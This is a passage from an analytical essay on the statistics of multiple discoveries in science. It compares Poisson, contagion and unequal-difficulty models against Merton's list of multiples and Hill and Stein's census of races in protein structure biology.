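The 624 multiples from the Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scientific papers and their citations, are the newest of the four collections and the least like the others. Li and colleagues found them by looking for papers that had displaced the same older work, rather than by searching the historical record for people who had made the same discovery.

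Their measure is the disruption index, or D-index. For any paper, it sorts later papers into three groups. Let N_i be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, N_j the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and N_k the number that cite the references but not the paper. Then

D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

Suppose 300 later papers cite only the new paper, 50 cite both it and its references, and 650 cite only the references. The index D is then (300 − 50)/1,000, or 0.25. A value close to 1 means that later scientists cite the new paper but not its references. Most papers score close to zero because their references include famous works that people still cite.

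Li and colleagues argue that the index mainly reflects a paper's competition with its most-cited reference. Citations are so unequal that this reference receives about 40 percent of the citations to a typical paper's references. A paper with a high D has therefore displaced its most-cited reference, much as light bulbs displaced candles. Li and colleagues argue that papers that have displaced the same reference have offered equivalent solutions to the same problem.

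To apply this, they selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, and grouped those that shared a most-cited reference. A group of two counts as a doublet and a group of three as a triplet. According to the caption to their graph, they also used a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, to identify the 624 multiples, but the paper does not describe how the model decided which papers belonged together. It describes only one use of a language model, in which a smaller version of Llama sorted papers into innovations of theory and innovations of method.

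The evidence that grouped papers contain the same discovery is thin. Li and colleagues assigned papers to 292 fields, such as molecular biology or discrete mathematics, and found that a high-D paper shared a field with its most-cited reference 62 percent of the time. Random pairing would give 1.5 percent. But scientists mostly cite work in their own field whether or not they displace it, so exceeding the random rate is weak evidence of a shared discovery. Two molecular biology papers can also have little else in common, and 38 percent of the high-D papers did not even share a field with the work they had supposedly displaced.

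Two papers may also replace the same older work in different ways, so a shared reference doesn't establish that they made the same discovery. One of the ten breakthroughs that Li and colleagues examine is a 1983 paper on simulated annealing, a general method of optimization. Its most-cited reference is a 1953 paper on using computers to calculate the properties of substances. Another paper could build on the same 1953 method, attract just as many citations and solve a problem unrelated to optimization. Grouping by shared reference would tend to treat the two as one discovery.

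Errors of this kind could create a long tail even if no two papers in the database had made the same discovery. A few classic works are the most-cited reference of a very large number of later papers, while most works are the most-cited reference of only one or two. Grouping papers by this reference therefore gives a few large groups and many small ones, and the group sizes partly reflect how popular the older works are. Li and colleagues use a power law to describe how citations are distributed among a paper's references, and a power law in the group sizes may reflect the same inequality.

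The method as described also sets no time window. Two papers that displaced the same classic 30 years apart would count as a doublet, although the later scientist might have read the earlier paper. Church and Turing show how hard it is to tell independent discoverers from successors. Li and colleagues count the two as independent, yet the caption to their graph gives "Church to Turing" as an example of one paper displacing another.

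### When one citation hides a multiple

The D-index can also hide multiples. The central example in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) is a pair of papers that announce the same breakthrough and receive equal credit. If 100 later papers cite both and nothing older, each paper has 100 citations in the N_i group and none in the others, so its D is 1, the maximum.

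Now suppose that one author hears of the other's work just before publication and cites it as a courtesy. All 100 later papers now cite that author's paper together with one of its references, so they move from N_i to N_j, and D drops from 1 to −1. The paper would fall below the 0.2 threshold and the doublet would become a singleton, even though the discovery has not changed.

Kim and colleagues built an alternative to the D-index that uses the wider citation network, and looked at the ten papers on which the two measures disagreed most. All ten involved simultaneous breakthroughs, although some were pairs of papers by the same authors, which would not count as multiples here.

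They also found that the D-index is a weak guide to which papers are breakthroughs. They compared 302 papers that had led to Nobel Prizes with the rest of a large database. Once they controlled for the number of citations and for their own measure, papers with a higher D-index were not significantly more likely to be among the 302. When they shuffled the citations at random while keeping each paper's number of citations and references, many of the prize-winning papers kept nearly the same D-index rank, which suggests that their high scores came largely from how many citations and references they had.

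These faults have opposite effects on the tail of the distribution of grades. Shared references can lengthen it by gathering unrelated papers into large false multiples. Citations between co-discoverers shorten it by removing members from genuine multiples, especially large ones, which contain more pairs of papers in which one might cite the other. Nobody can say which error is larger without checking individual groups. The tail in Merton's list, though only eleven cases, is stronger evidence against a single Poisson rate because it does not depend on what later scientists chose to cite.

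## Other processes that produce similar counts

Merton's list has too many large multiples for the apple tree model, so at least one of the model's assumptions must be wrong. Two are easy to doubt, because researchers hear about each other's successes and some discoveries are easier than others. Either fact changes the distribution of grades, and under some conditions both change it in exactly the same way.

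### When news of a success spreads

The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner examined the first possibility in two papers from 1983, *Historical distributions of multiple discoveries and theories of scientific change* and *Multiple discoveries in science*. According to Simonton, they started from a version of the zeitgeist theory that emphasizes communication, in which news of a success stops other searchers. They argued that a Poisson model with "negative contagion" therefore explains the grades better than the simple Poisson distribution.

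In a **contagious Poisson** model, each success can change the chance of the next one. In its simplest form, successes arrive at a rate a + bk, where a is the starting rate and k is the number of successes so far. If b is zero, the model reduces to the ordinary Poisson distribution. Each success makes the next one more likely if b is positive and less likely if b is negative, as Brannigan and Wanner supposed it to be.

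Suppose there are 1,000 possible discoveries with a starting rate of 1, and that each success lowers or raises the rate by a quarter.

| Discoverers | Negative contagion (b = −0.25) | Simple Poisson (b = 0) | Positive contagion (b = +0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | 368 | 368 |
| 1 | 418 | 368 | 325 |
| 2 | 178 | 184 | 180 |
| 3 | 34 | 61 | 80 |
| 4 | 2 | 15 | 31 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| 6 or more | 0 | fewer than 1 | 5 |

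The number of nulltons is the same in all three columns because contagion can't begin until somebody succeeds and the news spreads. Negative contagion turns many would-be triplets and quadruplets into singletons, while positive contagion lengthens the tail.

Four people who search independently, each with a 22 percent chance of success, would also produce exactly the numbers in the first column. Each can succeed only once, so every success leaves one fewer person who might still succeed. A historian could not tell from these counts whether news had stopped people or only a few had been trying.

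The ratio check shows whether contagion is positive or negative. The implied λ falls from 0.57 to 0.28 in the first column of the table and rises from 1.33 to 1.55 and then 1.77 in the last. It also rises on Merton's list, whereas negative contagion predicts a fall.

Simonton reached a similar conclusion in a 1986 reply, *Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance*. He estimated the contagion from his own list, Merton's, and Ogburn and Thomas's, and found it small and positive in all three. He also pointed out that the simple Poisson distribution is the limit of the contagious one as the contagion approaches zero. He argued that the mean and variance were so close that the two models made practically the same predictions, including a probability of more than one third that a possible discovery would go unmade.

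His result for the sign damages Brannigan and Wanner's model. It is less certain that the contagion is small, because he compared the mean and variance of the complete distribution, including the singletons and nulltons, whose numbers he had to estimate.

News could explain the dates of discoveries even if it does not explain the grades. In another 1986 paper, *Stochastic models of multiple discovery*, Simonton used a contagious Poisson model to explain why independent discoverers usually succeed at about the same time. If news of a discovery ends independent search, any other independent discoverer has to succeed soon after the first.

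### When some discoveries are easier than others

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 apples on Price's tree hang low and have a λ of 3, while the other 800 are high up and have a λ of 0.5. There are still 1,000 pickers (200 × 3 + 800 × 0.5 = 1,000), and they still choose independently.

| Pickers | All apples equally easy | 200 easy and 800 hard apples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | 495 |
| 1 | 368 | 272 |
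| 2 | 184 | 105 |
| 3 | 61 | 55 |
| 4 | 15 | 35 |
| 5 | 3 | 20 |
| 6 or more | fewer than 1 | 17 |

The pickers crowd around the low branches and leave more of the high apples untouched. Seventeen apples now have six or more pickers, and 16 or 17 of those are low ones, even though no picker encouraged another or heard any news.

A long tail is evidence against a model in which independent searchers face equally difficult problems, but independent searchers who face problems of unequal difficulty will also produce one. Li and colleagues present the tails in their four collections under the heading that multiple discoveries "are not independent", which a long tail does not establish.

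Real discoveries presumably vary in difficulty by degrees instead of falling into two groups. The standard mathematical treatment of such variation comes from *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (1920), a study of accidents and disease by the epidemiologist Major Greenwood and the statistician Udny Yule. They wanted to know whether some factory workers were especially prone to accidents or whether those who had several had just been unlucky.

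They assumed that each person has a λ of their own, which stays constant, and that the values of λ across the population follow what statisticians now call a gamma distribution. Its density is proportional to

λ^(r − 1) × e^(−cλ)

where r controls how unequal the values are, and the average λ is r/c. When r is large, everyone has nearly the same λ. When r is 1, the values follow an exponential curve, with many small ones and a few large ones. When r is close to zero, almost everyone has a λ near zero and a handful of people have nearly all the accidents.

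To find the probability of k accidents, we take the Poisson probability for each λ, weight it by how common that λ is, and add up the results. The product of the two formulas contains λ^(k + r − 1) × e^(−(c + 1)λ), which is another gamma curve with a known area. Writing q for 1/(c + 1), the answer is

P(k) = [r(r + 1)…(r + k − 1) / k!] × (1 − q)^r × q^k

This is the **negative binomial distribution**. Cook explains in a blog post that it originally described the number of failures before a fixed number of successes, such as missed free throws in basketball, so r was a whole number. The formula also works for fractional values of r, which makes it useful for overdispersed counts. A negative binomial's variance is larger than its mean by a factor of 1/(1 − q), whereas a Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean.

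One of Greenwood and Yule's examples covers nearly 650 women who made six-inch high-explosive shells, over a period of five weeks.

| Accidents | Women | Simple Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

The Poisson distribution predicts too few women with no accidents and too few with three or more. The negative binomial distribution corrects both errors. In Greenwood and Yule's goodness-of-fit test, chance would produce gaps as large as the remaining ones 29 percent of the time. This figure averaged 38 percent across 14 sets of accident data.

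They acknowledged that they had chosen the gamma distribution for "practical convenience". Many other skewed curves would have met their requirements, and they had no evidence for one over another. There is no such evidence for discoveries either, because nobody has measured the λ of each possible discovery. A good fit to the negative binomial distribution therefore suggests that the values are unequal, but does not show that they follow a gamma curve.

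### Why the counts cannot separate the two causes

Greenwood and Yule knew that unequal risk was only one explanation, since an accident might also change a worker's later risk, perhaps by making her nervous. They thought both causes were probably at work in practice. They also derived formulas for the case where an accident changes later risk, with separate rates for workers who had already had none, one, two or more accidents.

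The formulas were laborious to use and gave unstable results. Greenwood and Yule applied them to the number of cancer cases in each of 2,865 houses. The estimated rate was 0.13 for a house with no earlier case, 0.16 after one case, 0.95 after two and 0.61 after three. Only 27 houses had two or more cases. The last two estimates had probable errors of 0.26 and 0.42, meaning that each had only an even chance of being within that distance of the true value.

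Three years later, Florian Eggenberger and George Pólya modelled contagion differently, using coloured balls in an urn. Feller describes the scheme in *On the Theory of Stochastic Processes, with Particular Reference to Applications*. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds more balls of the same colour, so each colour becomes more likely every time it is drawn.

White balls stand for successful attempts at a discovery and black balls for failures. The urn starts with one white ball and 99 black ones, and after each draw we return the ball and add another of the same color. The first attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of success. If it succeeds, the next has a 2 in 101 chance. If it fails, the next has a 1 in 101 chance, and after 100 failures in a row the chance falls to 1 in 200.

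When there are many draws and each has a small chance of success, the number of white balls drawn approaches a limiting distribution. If λ is the average number of successes and d measures the contagion, the probability of no success is

P(0) = (1 + dλ)^(−1/d)

and the probability of k successes is

P(k) = [1 × (1 + d) × (1 + 2d) × … × (1 + (k − 1)d) / k!] × [λ/(1 + dλ)]^k × P(0)

This is Greenwood and Yule's distribution in a different notation, with r = 1/d. A contagion of d = 1, under which the first success doubles the chance of a second, gives the same distribution of counts as an exponential spread of difficulty without contagion.

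We can see why by imagining an observer who watches people attempt a discovery without knowing how hard it is. A success suggests that the discovery is easy, so the observer thinks another success is more likely. A long run of failures suggests that it is hard, so the observer thinks a success is less likely. If the observer starts with the right spread of possible difficulties, these forecasts equal the urn's actual chances at every draw. Each sequence of successes and failures therefore has the same probability in both cases, even though a success in the urn changes the chance of another, while a success here changes only what the observer knows.

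Even a complete record of when each attempt succeeded or failed therefore could not distinguish Pólya's urn from unequal difficulty. The a + bk model differs slightly because its rate does not decline during a run of failures. With positive contagion it also gives negative binomial counts, but its successes cluster towards the end of the period. Dates may still not distinguish it from unequal difficulty, because successes can also cluster towards the end if discoveries are unequally difficult and all become easier over time, as Lipton's critics said of theorems.

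Statisticians call the influence of one event on the next "true" contagion and the effect of unequal risks "false" or "apparent" contagion. In 1943 the mathematician William Feller observed that Greenwood and Yule had derived from false contagion the same distribution that Eggenberger and Pólya had derived from true contagion. Coly, Yao and colleagues (2016) trace this point through the later literature in *Distributions to model overdispersed count data* and conclude that the dichotomy is false, at least as a way of classifying distributions. The two causes are still different, and a researcher needs evidence other than the counts to tell them apart, such as letters showing that one discoverer had heard of another's progress.

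A negative binomial distribution can also arise in at least one other way. Coly and colleagues describe insects that lay eggs in scattered groups. If the number of groups follows a Poisson distribution and the number of larvae from each group follows a suitable skewed distribution, the total number of larvae is negative binomial. In science, a new method or instrument could correspond to a group of eggs, as Jones's work may have done for the HOMFLY polynomial. If such advances occurred at random and each produced a batch of discoverers, the counts could have the same distribution as those from Pólya's urn.

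### Merton's list again

Merton's list can at least show how much contagion or inequality it would take to produce the recorded grades. The table shows negative binomial fits to his 264 multiples for several values of r. The method is the same as for the truncated Poisson, so a chi-square over 5.99 again means a poor fit.

| Model | Doublets | Triplets | Quadruplets | Quintuplets | Six or more | Chi-square |
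|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Poisson | 156 | 73 | 25 | 7 | 2 | 19.3 |
| r = 4 | 162 | 67 | 24 | 8 | 3 | 10.4 |
| r = 1 | 167 | 61 | 23 | 8 | 5 | 5.2 |
| r close to 0 | 171 | 57 | 21 | 9 | 6 | 2.2 |
| Merton's list | 179 | 51 | 17 | 6 | 11 | – |

Under the contagion interpretation, each success raises the chance of the next by 1/r of its starting value. An increase of 25 percent (r = 4) is too small to produce an acceptable fit, but an increase of 100 percent (r = 1) is just enough. For Merton's list, at least, this is hard to reconcile with Simonton's view that the contagion is too small to matter. With r = 1, the variance of the complete distribution would be about 1.6 times its mean.

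The r = 1 model also gives a theoretical basis for the curve in which each grade has 37 percent as many cases as the grade below, because an exponential spread of difficulty produces exactly that pattern.

The fit is even better when r is close to zero. As r approaches zero, the distribution of grades, excluding nulltons, approaches the **logarithmic series**, in which the probability of grade k is proportional to q^k / k. Coly and colleagues credit the series to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who used it to describe how many species were represented by one, two, three or more individuals.

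With q = 0.5, the terms of the series for grades two to five are 1/8, 1/24, 1/64 and 1/160. The terms from grade two upwards sum to 0.1931 (the natural logarithm of 2, minus 0.5). Doublets should therefore make up 0.125/0.1931, or 64.7 percent, of the list, which is 171 of the 264. The same calculation gives 57 triplets, 21 quadruplets, 9 quintuplets and 6 larger multiples. The predicted average grade is 2.589, compared with Merton's 2.583, so q = 0.5 is very close to the best-fitting value.

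The logarithmic series also reproduces most of the rise in the ratio check. It predicts values of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, while Merton's counts give 0.85, 1.33, 1.76 and 8.0, so only the last is far off. Even if we count the multiples with six or more discoverers separately, chi-square is 6.2, below the threshold of 7.81 that applies with the extra row.

The tail of the logarithmic series lies between those of the Poisson distribution and the power law. The power law fits the merged counts slightly better, but the logarithmic series gives an expected 0.25 multiples with ten or more discoverers, which is closer to Merton's count of zero. Random search among very unequal discoveries is therefore enough to produce a long tail.

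Brannigan and Wanner's mechanism could operate in every case and still not show up in the totals. Suppose that ten people work on each discovery and that each can succeed only once, which is a form of negative contagion. Each person has a 30 percent chance of success on 200 easy discoveries and a 5 percent chance on 800 hard ones. Within either group, the implied λ falls from one grade to the next. When the groups are combined, it rises from 1.74 for doublets and triplets to 2.64 for triplets and quadruplets, because the higher grades come almost entirely from the easy discoveries.

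A positive estimate of contagion means only that the factors raising it, such as unequal difficulty or historians' preference for famous cases, outweigh any discouraging effect of news.

### Simonton's six simulations

Several of these complications can operate together, and the formulas then soon become unmanageable. In *Multiple discovery*, also from 1986, Simonton instead used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats a random process many times and tallies the outcomes. He built six successive models with the same basic random mechanism.

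The additions were of three kinds. The first was exhaustion, meaning that a search uses up its possibilities as it proceeds. The second was communication of both successes and failures. News of a failure can save others from repeating it, or discourage them from a problem they might have solved. The third was variation in the probability of success.

Simonton reports that the six models gave the same probability distribution for the grades of multiples but different numbers of nulltons. This agreement cannot hold for every kind of variation, because large differences between discoveries change the grades greatly, as the example of the tree with low and high branches shows.

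He also used thought experiments to examine a zeitgeist idea that the simulations left out, that one potential discovery may cause another. All six models treat discoveries as separate targets, but finding one may make the next possible, as Gödel's work did for Church and Turing.

Two models can produce similar numbers of multiples but different numbers of nulltons, as a small change to Price's tree shows. Suppose 500 people pick at random from the 1,000 apples. They then announce which apples they took, and another 500 people pick at random from the 607 or so that remain. The second group therefore can't repeat the first group's discoveries, but its members can still pick the same apples as each other.

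Now compare the result with a larger tree of 1,388 apples, where nobody hears any news and λ is 0.69.

| Pickers | 1,000 apples, with news halfway | 1,388 apples, no news |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 266 | 696 |
| 1 | 523 | 480 |
| 2 | 166 | 166 |
| 3 | 37 | 38 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 or more | 1 | 1 |

The two trees produce almost identical multiples, but people miss about a quarter of the apples on the first tree and half on the second. A historian who had only the first tree's multiples and fitted a simple Poisson distribution to them would estimate 696 nulltons, when there were actually 266.

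## Discoveries made once, discoveries never made and gaps in the record

Every figure for nulltons comes from a formula. Simonton argued in 1978 that success is improbable enough to leave "a large proportion of total failures", and he later put the proportion at more than one third. The Poisson share of nulltons, e^(−λ), exceeds one third when λ is below about 1.1.

For Merton's list, the value of λ depends on which grades one trusts.

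| Basis for λ | λ | Nulltons as a share of possible discoveries | Nulltons implied by 264 multiples | Singletons implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublets and triplets only | 0.85 | 43% | 540 | 460 |
| Price's tree | 1 | 37% | 370 | 370 |
| Best fit to all grades | 1.4 | 25% | 160 | 220 |

Moving λ from 0.85 to 1.4 cuts the implied number of nulltons by 70 percent. Chance variation in a list of this size adds more uncertainty. Around the best fit of 1.4, the 95 percent range for λ runs from about 1.2 to 1.6, which corresponds to a nullton share of 30 percent down to 20 percent. Even that range is too narrow, because it is calculated with a single λ for all discoveries, which is inconsistent with Merton's counts.

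Models that fit the counts better imply more nulltons (discoveries never made). If λ follows an exponential distribution across discoveries (the negative binomial model with r = 1), the best fit to Merton's list has 63 percent nulltons, or about 1,230. The fit improves further as r approaches zero, and the share of nulltons approaches 100 percent because nearly every possible discovery has a λ close to zero. The models that pass the chi-square test are therefore compatible with almost any share above 60 percent, while the simple Poisson model, which fails the test, gives 25 percent.

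### A model without nulltons

All of these estimates treat the first success and the later ones as products of the same process, which runs for a fixed time and then stops. Suppose instead that people keep working on a problem until somebody solves it, however long that takes. Other searchers do not hear the news at once, and some of them succeed before it reaches them. If the number of these further discoverers follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the probability of grade k is

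P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^(k − 1) / (k − 1)!

for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Grade zero cannot occur. Lipton and Regan's model of theorem proving has this form if every theorem eventually gets a proof, and their example with a three-month delay has a μ of 0.0125.

With μ = 1, singletons and doublets each have a probability of e^(−1), or 36.8 percent. The 63.2 percent of discoveries that are not singletons are multiples, so doublets make up 0.368/0.632, or 58.2 percent, of the multiples. That is 154 of Merton's 264. Triplets should be half as common as doublets, quadruplets a third as common as triplets, and quintuplets a quarter as common as quadruplets.

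| Grade | Model without nulltons (μ = 1) | Truncated Poisson (λ = 1.4) | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 160 | not recorded |
| 1 | 154 | 223 | not recorded |
| 2 | 154 | 156 | 179 |
| 3 | 77 | 73 | 51 |
| 4 | 26 | 25 | 17 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 2 | 2 | 11 |

Setting μ = 1 gives multiples an average grade of 2.582, compared with 2.583 on Merton's list, so it is practically the best-fitting value.

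From grade two upwards, the model without nulltons and the truncated Poisson differ by no more than four cases in any row. Neither fits Merton's counts, with a chi-square of 26.1 for the first and 19.3 for the second. Even if one were exactly right, a historian would need several thousand multiples to tell which.

Allowing for unequal difficulty corrects the new model, as it did the old one. If μ varies between discoveries according to an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.58, each grade has 37 percent as many cases as the grade below, as in the r = 1 model. The two models then make identical predictions for every grade from singletons (about 450) up. They differ only in the number of nulltons, with one predicting 1,230 and the other none.

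The agreement is exact because a curve that falls by a constant proportion has the same shape wherever it starts. The r = 1 model starts it at grade zero and the other starts it at grade one. A perfect record of every discovery ever made, singletons included, would fit both equally well. (Simonton's six simulations likewise disagreed about nulltons.)

Simonton's figure of more than one third therefore follows from his model, and the counts would look much the same if the true figure were zero. The counts also set no upper limit, because adding a million possible discoveries that nobody ever attempts would not change any number on Merton's list.

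The model without nulltons does, however, constrain how long problems should wait to be solved. If discoverers arrive at a steady rate, μ is that rate multiplied by the time the news takes to spread. A μ of 1 means that the average wait for the first success equals the delay in the news. If news takes a year to spread, people should solve a typical problem within about a year of its becoming solvable. Lipton and Regan's famous theorems took 25 years on average, which with a delay of one year gives a μ of only 0.04. A defender of the model could reply that most of those 25 years passed before the theorems were ripe, but would then need a way to date ripeness independently of the discovery.

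### Missing discoverers and missing doublets

Merton's list is surely incomplete from grade two upwards, although the calculations so far have treated it as complete in that range. The effect on λ depends on what is missing.

Suppose each discoverer independently has the same chance s of entering the historical record. A person at Price's tree who has a chance p of picking an apple then has a chance ps of picking it and leaving a record. The rest of the derivation stays the same, so the recorded grades still follow a Poisson distribution, but with a rate of sλ, and no one can detect the loss from the shape of the counts.

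If the record captures half of all discoverers, an estimated rate of 1.4 corresponds to a true rate of 2.8, and the share of nulltons is e^(−2.8), or 6 percent. Of the roughly 650 possible discoveries that the simple Poisson model infers from Merton's list, about 40 would be nulltons instead of 160. The other 120 would be discoveries that people made but nobody recorded. Nearly 500 would be multiples, because many recorded singletons would be doublets or triplets. This result is close to Merton's picture of science, although it uses the same list and formula as Simonton's.

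The assumption that every discoverer has the same chance of disappearing from the record is perhaps unrealistic, since somebody usually gets the credit. But losses also look like a lower μ in the model without nulltons. If the first discoverer always enters the record and half of the others are lost, a true μ of 2 looks like a μ of 1.

Simonton suspected that historians overlook multiples with few discoverers. If Merton's list contains only half of the doublets, the true count is 358, not 179. The average grade then falls from 2.58 to 2.35 and the best-fitting λ falls to 0.9, which raises the share of nulltons to 41 percent and their number to about 790. Historians may also have made the opposite mistake and accepted doublets that were not independent. The story of Wallis's page numbers suggests that this is easy to do.

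| Fault in Merton's list | Corrected λ | Nulltons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 25% |
| Half of all discoverers are missing | 2.8 | 6% |
| Half of the doublets are missing | 0.9 | 41% |
| A quarter of the doublets were not independent | 1.6 | 20% |

Modern data suggest how discoverers go missing from the record. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, followed teams of structural biologists who lost a race to publish the shape of a protein. Of the teams that had completed their work, 85 percent still published it. Teams that had collected their data but not finished were harder to recognize as co-discoverers. Those that carried on released their results 2.1 years after the winner, on average. Their papers' titles were less likely to contain "structure" and more likely to contain words such as "function" or "mechanism". A historian might mistake such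 a paper for a follow-up to the winner's discovery, although the team had set out to make the same discovery.

Singletons are hard to confirm for a related reason. Once a result is famous, few people in the field can still find it independently. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* points out that one can rarely verify a singleton unless the discovery was neglected for a long time, as Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity were. Even Mendel's discovery was not a singleton under Merton's broad definition, because several other scientists found the same laws decades later.

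### A census of proteins

The models also predict what share of the discoveries people make should be multiples. Price's tree, with a λ of 1, gives 42 percent. The best-fitting Poisson distribution gives 54 percent, the r = 1 model 37 percent, the logarithmic series 28 percent and the model without nulltons 63 percent. Testing these predictions requires a record that includes singletons, such as the Protein Data Bank.

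Structural biologists deposit a structure in the bank at about the time they submit a paper on it. The bank keeps the structure confidential until release, usually two to six months later. Two teams can therefore both finish before either can see the other's result.

To find such cases, Hill and Stein (2024), in their *Online Appendix*, grouped proteins whose amino-acid sequences were at least 50 percent similar. The first structure released in each group was the winner. They kept a later team only if it shared no author with the winning team and had deposited its own structure before the winner's release.

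One of the races was for the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein. A team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited its version on March 27, 2013, and a team at Leiden University followed a week later. The bank released Irvine's structure in June and Leiden's in August. Leiden had collected its data seven months before Irvine. But if Leiden had taken another three months to finish, Hill and Stein would not have counted the race.

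Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in their sample, or about 5 percent. Clancy gives 2.9 percent as the rate of multiple discovery, but in the published paper that figure is a project's chance of losing such a race.

Neither figure is quite the share of discoveries that are multiples, because many projects in the bank revisit proteins whose shapes were already known. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), a companion paper on the quality of rushed research, provides a better figure. Of the 20,434 structures it covers that were the first of their kind, 7 percent had been in a race. Under a Poisson distribution, that share corresponds to a λ of about 0.14, compared with the 0.06 implied by 2.9 percent.

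Seven percent is far below even the lowest prediction from Merton's list. A λ of 1 or more cannot describe the typical discovery in structural biology, at least with a window of a few months.

The census also supplies the singletons that Merton's list lacks, but it still cannot settle the number of nulltons. The Poisson model with a λ of 0.14 implies that 87 percent of possible structures went undiscovered during the period, and it predicts that about 4.7 percent of races, or 76 of the 1,611, involved three or more teams. The model without nulltons needs a μ of 0.07 to produce the same share of multiples, and it predicts 3.6 percent, or 58 races. Hill and Stein report 5.6 percent, or 90 races, but their final sample has 1,611 winners and 1,668 losers, which leaves room for at most 57 races with more than one loser. The higher figure may date from before they excluded ambiguous cases. A count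 of 90 is closer to the Poisson model's prediction, but a count of 57 would be closer to that of the model without nulltons.

### Why the census has so few multiples

Part of the gap comes from Hill and Stein's strict definition. They wanted to measure the penalty for losing a race, so they needed a clear winner. They dropped races in which the bank released the two structures less than two weeks apart and cases in which a journal published both papers together, although these are some of the clearest multiples.

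Their window is also much shorter than Merton's. In a separate analysis, Hill and Stein added 1,778 teams that had collected data before the winner's release but deposited their structures only afterwards. The comparable sample of late races had 979 losing teams. If each added team had been working on a different protein, the share of multiples would rise from 7 percent to about 20 percent. That estimate is generous, since a team can use the winning structure to finish its own. But it leaves out teams that gave up and teams that were still growing crystals when they learned of the winning structure. Nobody has counted these two groups, but including them might bring the share closer to the 28 percent of the logarithmic series.

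The rest of the gap probably reflects which discoveries end up on a list. Clancy points out that collections of multiples show only that independent discovery is possible, because their compilers did not try to survey all ideas. He also argues that important problems attract more researchers, so the most famous discoveries are the most likely to have several discoverers.

Hill and Stein tested the second idea by predicting how many citations a protein's structure would receive from facts scientists knew beforehand, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how many papers had already discussed it. They found that the structures with the highest predicted citations were in races more than 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 6 percent for those with the lowest. Papers from races also received more citations, averaging 26 in five years, against 17 for other papers.

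The effect is real but small. A rate of 10 percent corresponds to a λ of about 0.2, a fifth of Price's. But the most promising tenth of proteins is a much broader group than the discoveries historians write about, and most of these proteins would never appear on a list like Merton's.

A hypothetical set of 100,000 possible discoveries illustrates how much selection could matter. In this set, 1 percent are important and have a λ of 1, and the rest have a λ of 0.05.

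| | Possible discoveries | Discoveries made | Multiples | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 1,000 | 632 | 264 | 42% |
| Ordinary | 99,000 | 4,828 | 120 | 2% |
| All | 100,000 | 5,460 | 384 | 7% |

A historian who collected only important multiples would find the same distribution of grades as in Price's tree, while someone who surveyed the whole field would find the 7 percent that Hill and Stein found. Both results would be correct. The historian could also correctly infer that 37 percent of the important discoveries went unmade, but would be wrong to extend that figure to science in general, where the share would be 95 percent.

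Structural biology cannot be quite as unequal as the example. In the example, a fifth of all multiples have three or more discoverers, whereas Hill and Stein found at most 5.6 percent. The example better describes science as a whole, in which a few celebrated problems attract many researchers and most fields resemble the study of proteins. The other studies Clancy reviews, based on surveys, new technical terms, citations and patent disputes, also find low rates for ordinary work, from 5.6 percent down to 0.02 percent.

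Memorable cases seem to distort the impressions of even people inside a field. The 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed guessed, on average, that a newly completed project had a 27 percent chance of being scooped before publication. The measured chance was 2.9 percent overall, and 8.1 percent in a subsample chosen to match the survey question, in which one of the teams had published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

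### Looking for discoveries that somebody missed

One can also estimate nulltons without using grades, by asking what would happen if a discoverer gave up. Clancy supposes that somebody else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing the same idea each year. The probability that nobody has done so after 20 years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54 to 67 percent. If an important idea has a 10 percent chance each year, the probability falls to 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent.

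The calculation depends on the annual chance staying constant for two decades. Clancy notes that the chance might rise as researchers fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as they move on to other subjects. The calculation also covers only ideas that someone has already had, which may be easier than those no one has had.

The closest thing to an observed nullton is a discovery that one scientific community made and another, cut off from it, did not. The First World War separated Allied scientists from those in the Central Powers. According to a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger that Clancy describes, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 percent. The titles of the two sides' papers also grew less alike in each year of the war, whereas one might expect the two sides to have kept working in parallel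 if discoveries were nearly inevitable.

The Cold War separated researchers for longer. Clancy cites work by Borjas and Doran on Soviet mathematicians, including Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold, who developed subjects that got much less attention in the United States. After the Iron Curtain fell, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He had already asked everyone in America who might have known how to solve it. Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems.

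These cases are hard to reconcile with the view that any discovery within reach soon gets made. They fit better with Merton's own claim that inevitability depends on enough investigators turning to a problem, since few Americans had turned to these problems. The cases also don't show that either side missed many very important results. American mathematicians began citing Soviet papers far more often once the isolation ended, but the total number of papers and the citations they received changed little. Clancy suggests that the most important results may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or that mathematicians on both sides may have found them independently.

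## What the counts can say about chance, zeitgeist and genius

The Poisson fit has long been the main argument for explaining multiple discoveries by chance. Simonton (2018), in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*, still held that the fit sends any deterministic explanation "immediately into the trashcan". He reasons that if society made discoveries inevitable, multiples with many discoverers should be far more common than doublets. In fact, doublets outnumber all multiples with three or more discoverers combined, and singletons outnumber all multiples.

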